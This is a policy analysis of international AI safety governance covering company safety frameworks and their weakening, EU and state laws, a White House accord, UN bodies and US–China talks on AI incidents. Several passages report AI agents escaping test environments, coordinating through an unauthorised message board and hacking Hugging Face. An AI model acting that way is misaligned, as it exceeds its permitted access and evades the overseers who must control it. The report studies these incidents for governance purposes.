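Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the 2023 White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The companies averaged 53 percent, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. They averaged only 17 percent on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), and 11 scored zero. A company with excellent security would also score zero if it kept the details secret, so the low average may reflect secrecy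 more than poor security. Companies that signed early tended to score higher, which fits what Downs and colleagues expected, that the keenest join first.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious, a better comparison may be the 54 percent that a framework combining the best provisions from all twelve would score. The researchers assessed the documents, not the companies' conduct. Their organisation had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework.

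The developer xAI's safety framework shows why the wording matters. The draft included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, a model whose cyberattack abilities exceeded them. The final framework, published the following month, omitted the thresholds.

Zhu then compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers that share to just under half.

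Readers would often have missed the loosening. For the eight revisions that came with an explanation, Zhu judged that readers could not clearly identify 64 percent of the significant changes from the explanation, and changes that weakened a framework were harder to spot than those that strengthened it. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions when it replaced a threshold that mentioned a doubling of the pace of AI research with one that had no number.

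These figures depend on fine judgements about wording. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. No other person coded the changes independently of Zhu. But Zhu published the coding and the supporting quotations, so others can check them.

California now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change, and the EU code requires a changelog. A company can satisfy either rule with a general explanation that doesn't list each weakened commitment. Zhu would require such a list. In revisions completed before California's law took effect, 78 percent of changes weakened a commitment, compared with 72 percent afterwards. This doesn't suggest that the threat of fines made companies promise less, but the comparison covers too few revisions to rule it out.

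### Can a large market make rules for everyone?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to regulate foreign companies without an international agreement. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules, and may apply them everywhere because running two versions of its business would cost more. Other governments may also copy the rules, sometimes at the urging of companies that already follow them.

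Safety testing seems well suited to this because a developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a dangerous capability found in testing for Europe is just as dangerous in Brazil. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the EU code. France's Mistral, which had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, also signed the code, while xAI signed only its safety chapter.

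However, Meta refused to sign the code, and the Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. A company can test a model once for every market, but it decides separately whether to sell in each one, and in 2024 Meta withheld some models from Europe. A company can also keep its legal duties apart from its wider promises. Anthropic has a separate compliance document that closely follows California's wording. Zhu found that the company had moved commitments on security audits from its main policy to that document without drawing attention to the change.

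The EU has also hesitated over its own law. In July 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A government considering copying the Act could reasonably wait to see how the Act works in practice. But the delay left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach them.

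The EU did more to pass safety frameworks on than to originate them, since its code came nearly two years after Anthropic's first policy. There is stronger evidence that California directly influenced another legislature. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York adopted much of it within months. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* suggests that California's law may reach conduct outside the state, while New York's applies only within New York.

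The federal government could still stop that spread. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". New York enacted its RAISE Act despite the order.

### The company that went first changes its mind

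In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that pausing alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on. This is the free-riding problem Barrett describes in treaties, and it resembles Finland's reason for leaving the landmine ban. A developer can make this argument sincerely and still weaken the norm, because every developer can say the same about the others. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several companies measured their risks relative to competitors, which could let them all lower their standards together.

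When version 3.0 took effect, the policy that had earned the highest score from Stelling and colleagues was no longer in force. Zhu counted 86 significant changes in the new version. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one, and 26 were new. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, so it met the Seoul condition of giving reasons. But loosening them is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high, because that promise did not depend on what competitors did.

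The same month, companies at the New Delhi summit made new commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures, according to Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Better testing could improve safety for people who speak those languages, since a filter that works in English may fail in Swahili. Neither commitment covers what a company should do when a test finds a dangerous capability. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors, but that these subjects "didn't make it to the official outcome".

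### Auditors by New Year's Eve

A run of accidents brought safety back to Washington's attention. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

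- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The six companies include all five that Epoch AI places at the frontier of computing power, but no Chinese developer. All six had already published safety frameworks. The accord calls for what those frameworks most often lacked. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve did not mention internal audit. A company that gave an outside auditor real access would do considerably more than the Seoul text required.

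But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The White House also does not always share the companies' commitment to publication. In August it had no plans to publish its own voluntary procedure for vetting frontier models before release, Forlini (2026) reported, so only participating companies would know the details.

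In December the six companies agreed that by the 31st each would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The norm has therefore become more binding but somewhat less demanding. A large developer in California must now publish a framework and can be fined for misleading the public about whether it follows it, which was not the case in 2023. But except under the EU code, developers still largely choose what their frameworks say about stopping, and companies have used that freedom to loosen many of their promises.

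Auditors may not correct this. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current text treats every unannounced weakening as the new baseline. The White House timetable also sets the deadline for hiring auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, which the companies will write themselves.

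## What has the United Nations route produced for AI?

Since 2024, members of the United Nations have agreed on several general texts about AI and decided to set up a scientific panel and a series of meetings called the Global Dialogue. They have not agreed on any rule that a developer would have to follow. Every government can take part in the UN's work on AI. Most of the safety rules that now apply to frontier developers came from companies, two American states and the EU, and almost no other government had a part in them.

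### Two rivals, two resolutions

The General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, without a vote. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 states co-sponsored the text. The legal analysis *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024) explains that governments encouraged one another to regulate AI at home and to reduce its risks before anyone deploys a system. They did not set rules, plan a treaty or propose an international body. They also reasoned that badly designed or misused AI would hold back the UN's development goals, which probably widened the resolution's appeal by giving countries without AI developers a reason to care about safety.

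Some in the developing world thought the resolution did not go far enough. In *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the South Centre, Munoz Tellez (2024) wrote that governments had recognised some of the risks, "though not sufficiently".

China followed with a resolution on capacity building. The 25 June draft, *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), lists 28 sponsors, none of them in the G7 or the EU. By the time the Assembly adopted it the following week, again without a vote, it had more than 140. Fortune (2024) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its help. The growth in sponsors is only weak evidence of a norm cascade, because a government gives up almost nothing by sponsoring a text that nobody opposes.

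Governments repeated in the Chinese-led resolution that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but most of the text is about training, finance and infrastructure. They also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that a Chinese diplomat could quote when objecting to American chip controls.

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, including one to create the scientific panel and the Dialogue.

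| Decision | Support | On safety | What it created |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led resolution, March 2024 | No vote, over 120 co-sponsors | Reduce risks before deployment, through national rules | Nothing |
| China-led resolution, July 2024 | No vote, over 140 sponsors | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" | A report on developing countries' needs |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | No vote | Promote human oversight of AI | A promise of the panel and Dialogue |
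| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | No vote | A subject for research and discussion | The panel and Dialogue |
| Panel appointments, February 2026 | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | None | 40 members, serving until February 2029 |

### A vote on forty experts

Governments took another eleven months to agree on how the panel and the Dialogue would work. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records what each side wanted from Resolution 79/325. The EU had pressed for an independent panel and for a Dialogue that included companies, researchers and campaigners. The Group of 77 and China, which represents more than 130 developing countries, had put capacity building first and said it had shown "considerable flexibility" to reach a deal. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, a limit that negotiators had already written into a July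 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025).

The Trump administration let the resolution pass without a vote but opposed the panel's proposed members. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 people Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports 117 votes in favor and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian nominee with links to a state-owned bank. Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea, all close American partners, joined an EU statement welcoming the panel.

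The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In the panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the members warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Tanner and colleagues write that the co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because these would have politicised the evidence.

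The panel has been more specific about dangerous AI than governments have been at the UN. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel's September brief on AI agents described how agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, which probably makes it easier for them to name a company.

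The panel's independence is still in dispute. Before the panel started work, Britain urged it to publish its procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. A critique in Tech Policy Press, which Tanner and colleagues list, argued that the preliminary report did not establish that the panel was independent.

### Where governments agreed in Geneva

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries, almost twice as many as endorsed the New Delhi declaration. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, though other estimates are higher. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

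The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The abstract in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI could do a lot for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity as well as gaining access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so closing them needs investment and cooperation.
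- Governments should protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place for governments to coordinate.

None of these would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. In a United Nations transcript of the meeting, a speaker recalls that Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them. Neither is among the four areas.

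The agreement on human rights also looks weaker in governments' own statements. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compares several of them. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, and neither did Turkey or Japan. Japan's omission suggests that the division is not simply between democracies and autocracies, or between rich and poor countries.

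Uruguay, which had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, mentioned human rights in its own statement, but the Group did not. One would expect such an omission if more than 130 governments must agree on every line. However, the same governments had accepted both 2024 resolutions, which mention human rights. They seem willing to accept the phrase when others propose it, but many would not use their own speaking time to raise it.

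Access to technology was the easiest subject. An EJIL: Talk! analysis argues that it is the one theme that could lead to actual commitments, because development is already part of the UN's work. The analysis found very little in the statements about which forum should deal with AI as a danger to peace and security.

### Who deals with security risks?

The Dialogue can't take up military AI, and the General Assembly's talks on that subject are informal. The Security Council has more authority, and in September 2026 France used its turn as president to hold a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the Council should consider these risks because AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge useful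 for cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

The White House's Michael Kratsios replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has a veto, so the Council can discuss frontier AI but can't adopt a rule that Washington opposes. Meanwhile, the two leading AI powers have made their own narrow deal on AI incidents.

Governments lack a forum despite their interest in AI. They raised it in 128 of the 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

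### What New York is supposed to deliver

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. Their task is harder than that of the Geneva co-chairs, who wrote down what they thought governments' statements had in common. The new co-chairs must hold consultations at which governments themselves agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

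A list of priorities would still be far from a rule, but it could matter if governments included the testing of frontier models, because the next co-chairs or panel report could then build on it. If the list covered only access, capacity building and children, governments would only confirm what the Geneva co-chairs had already written.

The first co-chairs conceded that governments still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, so most of what they have to negotiate remains unsettled. Experts at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out that the Assembly has so far authorised only one more session. The governments in New York may therefore also have to argue about whether to hold a third.

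### The campaign for red lines

Some campaigners want prohibitions instead of priorities. In September 2025, as leaders arrived for the General Assembly, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission. Ressa announced the appeal in the Assembly hall, and Bengio signed it. They now co-chair a panel that makes no policy recommendations, so they have to keep their advocacy separate from its work.

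After the Geneva session, five coalitions of campaign groups set out a more detailed list in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on these systems and uses:

- mass surveillance based on faces or other physical traits
- social scoring that leads to people being treated badly
- manipulative or deceptive design
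- AI that enables lethal force
- AI that makes targeting decisions without meaningful human control
- AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

The coalitions argue that governments have already accepted the principle. In the US-led resolution of 2024, governments called on one another to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. But they did not name any such systems, so each government could decide that none of its own qualified. A list like the coalitions' would remove some of that freedom, which makes it more useful but also harder to negotiate.

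Several items would still need more precise wording. Applying the ban on AI that increases the threat from biological weapons would require deciding how much help a model must give before the ban covers it. Ministers in Seoul promised to settle such questions with risk thresholds but never did. The item on lethal force has a different problem, because military uses are outside the Dialogue's mandate.

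Governments have mostly not taken up the proposal for red lines. The four areas of convergence include no prohibition, and in early December 2026 no agreement on red lines was in sight by the end of the year. At the Security Council in September 2025, two days after the campaign began, Kratsios rejected central control and global governance of AI altogether.

Child protection may be the exception. Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge in Geneva, three weeks after the G7 promised coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. Most countries already outlaw such images, so governments would have to change little to adopt a ban, though companies whose models can produce the images might have to do more. Working on a ban could also give states practice in agreeing on what an AI system must never do.

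### Washington's alternative at the G20

The United States told the General Assembly that the panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its representative said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Neither body can regulate anything, so the objection makes sense mainly as a warning that they might later gain that power.

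The United States has also promoted its own approach in smaller groups. In June 2026, it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a "pro-growth" approach to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. Then, as chair of the G20, it asked the other members not to create any new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

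G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September and agreed on the "Carolina principles" for emerging technology. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that, under the principles, governments should fund basic research, help companies bring discoveries to market and encourage the "trusted adoption" of technology. They should use each industry's existing rules where they can, and write new ones only for really new problems. Kratsios gave the example of delivery drones, which aviation rules were not designed for.

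A government could use the same principle to justify rules on frontier models, since no older law was written for software that might help a novice make a nerve agent. But whoever wanted the rule would bear the burden of proof. In 2019 the G20 endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, which include safety. The G20's membership has hardly changed since, so the difference in emphasis probably has more to do with which country held the presidency.

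The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, praised the ministers for reaching consensus and complained that people "sometimes like to stay out of consensus to make a point". The United States had itself stayed out of consensus at the UN in February. G20 leaders may decide whether to accept the American request when they meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

Britain takes the G20 chair next, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the position to broker a worldwide agreement on AI. In *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that Burnham sees Britain as an "honest broker" because of its ties to the United States, China and the EU and the expertise of its AI Security Institute. Burnham promised a middle way between AI's benefits and dangers, which leaves the terms of the agreement open.

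The G20 has some advantages for this purpose. Unlike the G7, it includes China. The EU and the African Union are also members, so it represents about half of the UN's member states. But it works by consensus, and President Trump has called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX". Burnham would therefore need either a text mild enough for Washington to accept or a change in the US position.

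### Does a seat for everyone make a norm stronger?

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the UN its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than what all of them will accept. The record since 2024 supports both points, with some complications.

The best evidence that the UN route adds legitimacy may be China's treatment of two scientific reports. In Paris, a Chinese envoy had disparaged the *International AI Safety Report*. When the UN created a panel with a similar task, China voted for its members and asked them to treat capacity building as a "core issue". Bengio has led both efforts, so Beijing was probably not objecting to him. But China may instead have welcomed the UN panel because it covers more subjects that matter to developing countries, or because the United States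 did not welcome it.

Giving states equal seats does not ensure that everyone affected can take part. The five coalitions complained that campaigners had few chances to speak directly with governments in Geneva, that women and Indigenous people were poorly represented, and that people from developing countries needed help getting visas.

Universal membership also did not prevent a legitimacy backlash. Objections to a club usually come from weak states it left out, but at the UN the objection came from the United States, which had the most to lose from being outvoted. An American diplomat could defend the objection on more than self-interest, because nearly all the Assembly's members have no frontier developer and could vote for restrictions whose burden would fall mostly on one or two other countries. Those members would reply that they already bear risks from models they had no say in building.

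The criticism that UN agreements contain only what every government will accept is accurate for the texts that passed without a vote. Even in 2024, when the United States led the drafting, governments agreed only to encourage national rules. But the G20, a smaller forum with roughly 20 members, has not done better lately. Its members agreed on principles mainly about innovation.

The General Assembly can also act without consensus. It appointed the panel by majority vote over United States opposition, and it could adopt red lines the same way. But a majority can't bind the states it outvotes, and a resolution on frontier models that lacked American support would not cover most of the developers.

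The panel avoids this difficulty because it depends more on members and evidence than on agreement among all governments. Its reports can't oblige anyone to test a model, but a ministry with no AI experts can use them to question a company or prepare for a negotiation. The members' terms run until February 2029, almost two years after the last Dialogue session that governments have agreed to so far.

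## Which route suits which AI safety norm?

The UN's talks have so far produced no rule for developers, and people who want stronger norms disagree about what to try next. Some would start with a club of like-minded states and open it to others later. Others would start with the United States and China, or with every state at once, or run several separate efforts in parallel and link them through shared technical work. Most argue about AI rules in general, but a duty to report accidents, a testing rule and a ban each depend on a different set of countries.

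### Four strategies and their premises

Kristina Fort (2024) compares several of these strategies in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety*. Fort considers three options for who should write technical standards for frontier models: the signatories of the Seoul leaders' declaration (ten countries and the EU), those signatories plus China, or a process open to all countries.

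Starting with the Seoul group makes sense if governments that trust one another can agree on strict standards soon, and if others will later have a reason to accept them. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues propose a way to create that reason:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for regulating AI developers.
2. A new international organisation checks each country's regulation and certifies the countries that meet the standards. It does not certify companies or individual models.
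3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They can also refuse to sell uncertified countries the specialised chips that AI developers need.

Trager and colleagues borrow from the FATF's work on money laundering and from the UN agencies for shipping and aviation. Aviation shows how certifying countries can work when a universal forum writes the rules and a large market enforces them. ICAO, where every member has a vote, sets the safety standards, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides for itself whether a country supervises its airlines well enough to meet them. In January 2014 the FAA decided that India did not. Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until April 2015, after India had strengthened its regulator.

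Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that the United States and China are the only AI superpowers and should talk to each other first about the gravest risks. The premise is that a deal between them would cover nearly all frontier development, and that no deal could do so without them.

Supporters of a universal forum first point to the countries that have been left out. For *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), an advisory body appointed by the UN secretary-general examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none. The advisory body's premise was that people who live with a technology should have a say in its rules, and that rules written without them will leave gaps.

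Fort thinks the three groups could all work at the same time, with the safety institutes keeping their standards consistent. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment likewise expect AI governance to be a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. The July 2026 update of *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, whose authors include Trager and Yoshua Bengio, applies a similar idea to the summits. It recommends two tracks of participation, a lasting secretariat, an agenda coordinated between hosts, and separate technical meetings. These changes are meant to let the public side of the summits keep growing without crowding out work on frontier AI, which happened when the summits changed subject with each host.

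### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI, but held no second round before President Biden left office. The two-power route then saw little activity until September 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held the first session of their new AI dialogue as part of their regular trade talks.

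Xi then visited Washington. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. Within a day, both governments announced in separate statements that they would set up the incident channel and continue the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promised one "in November 2026". Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

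The fullest public account of the agenda comes from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account that belongs to China's state broadcaster. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, someone close to the Chinese negotiators says that the two sides planned to take up concrete problems in November. The article suggests three:

- how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
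- which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one
- how to let China take full part in discussions of AI, and bring in more countries

Bessent gave an American version on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

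It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Washington may count that discussion as the exchange, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication about AI risks and does not mention a session of the dialogue. Five days later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the exchange as scheduled for November in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of such an exchange.

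Almost all the evidence for the Shenzhen agreement on military AI comes from an interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A single drone strike would need a human under the first version but perhaps not under the second.

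In Xinhua's account, Xi asked only that AI in general stay under human control. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day, which contains a paragraph on nuclear war but nothing on AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). In 2024, by contrast, the US and Chinese governments both published the Biden–Xi statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

| | United States | China | Still missing |
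|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A channel "for SI incidents" (for "super intelligence", meaning AI) | A channel "for AI incidents" | What counts as an incident, the deadline for reporting it, who answers |
| Dialogue | Next exchange "by November 2026" | Next exchange "in November 2026" | Any account of that exchange |
| Human control | Bessent: a human in every major military operation | Xi: AI "always remains under human control" | A joint text, and a meaning for "major" and "involved" |
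| Guardrails | Trump: at least "minimum guardrails" | No such phrase in Xinhua's account | What the minimum is |

The last row comes from an NBC interview summarised in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi had not gone into what "minimum" meant. On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work.

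So the two-power route has produced announcements quickly but has been slow to produce definitions. Encouragingly, the presidents discussed AI risks in Shenzhen even though the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier. Keeping chips out of the September talks may have helped. But a channel is useful only if both sides answer calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December, which gives them another chance to publish a text.

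### Three norms, four questions

Whether a route suits a norm depends on who must take part, whether outsiders can undermine the norm, whether anyone can check compliance, and what would persuade outsiders to join. Bans have two columns because the answers differ so much between military and criminal bans.

| | Reporting serious incidents | Testing models before release | Ban on major military action without a human decision | Ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse images |
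|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Any two states can start | Hosts of nearly all frontier developers | Rival military powers | Police almost everywhere |
| Can outsiders undermine it? | Hardly | Yes, with untested models | Yes, by letting machines decide faster | Partly, by sheltering offenders |
| Can others check? | Only if the incident reaches them | For released models | Hardly at all | Partly, by testing products |
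| What would persuade outsiders | Warnings | Access to members' markets | The same restraint from rivals | Most already agree |
| Where to start | The United States and China, then everyone | A club, with a technical track that includes China | The United States and China, then other nuclear powers | A universal forum |

### Warning other states about incidents

Incident reporting is the easiest of these norms to start with a few states. Two states that warn each other are better off even if nobody else joins, and adding a third doesn't reduce the benefit to the first two. Missile launch notices between China and Russia, and between India and Pakistan, work in a similar way.

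The two sides need a common scale first, which is presumably why 玉渊谭天 puts grading at the top of its agenda. Suppose both grade incidents from 1 to 10, but Washington reports anything from 6 upwards and Beijing only from 9. A Chinese developer then loses control of a model for a day, which both would grade at 8. Beijing doesn't report it, as its rule allows. If American intelligence finds out, Washington will probably conclude that Beijing hid the incident, and the channel will have reduced trust between the two sides.

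Checking compliance is harder for AI incidents than it was for nuclear accidents. On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had told anyone about the explosion. An AI agent that escapes from its test environment leaves evidence abroad only if it reaches a computer abroad. If the developer catches it before then, the developer's staff may be the only people who know. Laws that make companies report incidents to their own government would help, because governments can only share information they have. California has such a law. Jerry McNerney, a state senator there, told 玉渊谭天 that California could move first and build trust while the federal government moved slowly. A US state can't make a treaty, but it could show other governments what a useful incident report looks like.

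A channel with two members leaves other countries out. If an AI agent built in California or Hangzhou broke into a hospital network in Kenya, neither the United States nor China would have promised to tell the Kenyan government. Opening the channel to every country would fix that, and universal forums can sometimes act quickly. After Chernobyl, governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents through the IAEA and adopted it five months after the explosion. It helped that they had all just seen the same disaster, and that the convention covered sharing information and did not limit anyone's reactors.

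Most outsiders would join to get the warnings. A country with its own AI developer might hesitate, because a report could embarrass the company or become an argument for sanctions. ICAO's rules address a similar fear in aviation by having investigators look into accidents to prevent future ones, without assigning blame. Members of an AI channel could promise not to penalise a country on the basis of its own prompt report, though a member that had just suffered a serious attack might find that promise hard to keep.

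### Testing models before release

Abiri argues that Washington and Beijing should discuss testing next, since incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. He thinks one obstacle is the idea, now American policy, of preserving the American lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead, and Bessent later called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

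The main difficulty with a testing norm, as that reluctance suggests, is that developers in countries that haven't adopted it can get ahead while developers in member countries run their tests.

Trager and colleagues would address this with import bans. Taken literally, their proposal would now be very hard to enforce. If engineers at a car maker in an uncertified country used a local model to design a brake, the finished car would have AI in its supply chain. Customs officers couldn't detect that, and nearly every manufacturer will soon use AI in similar ways. A ban on uncertified models and on online services that run them would be narrower and much easier to enforce. It could still provoke the kind of retaliation the EU faced over airlines, particularly from states that can buy Chinese models instead.

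A reward for members may work better than a ban. If five large markets each require six weeks of testing, a developer that goes through them one after another waits 30 weeks. If the five governments accept one another's results, a developer in any of them waits only six. Developers elsewhere would press their own governments to join, and the club could offer this benefit to members without taxing anyone outside. But developers gain only from approvals they need, so the United States, the EU or both would have to take part.

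Accepting foreign test results requires trust in how the tests were run, and safety institutes matter more to that trust than diplomats do. Anyone with access to a released model can repeat a test, so a club could recheck a sample of its members' results. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders would have to rely on the national regulator, which is why Trager and colleagues want regulators to be inspected.

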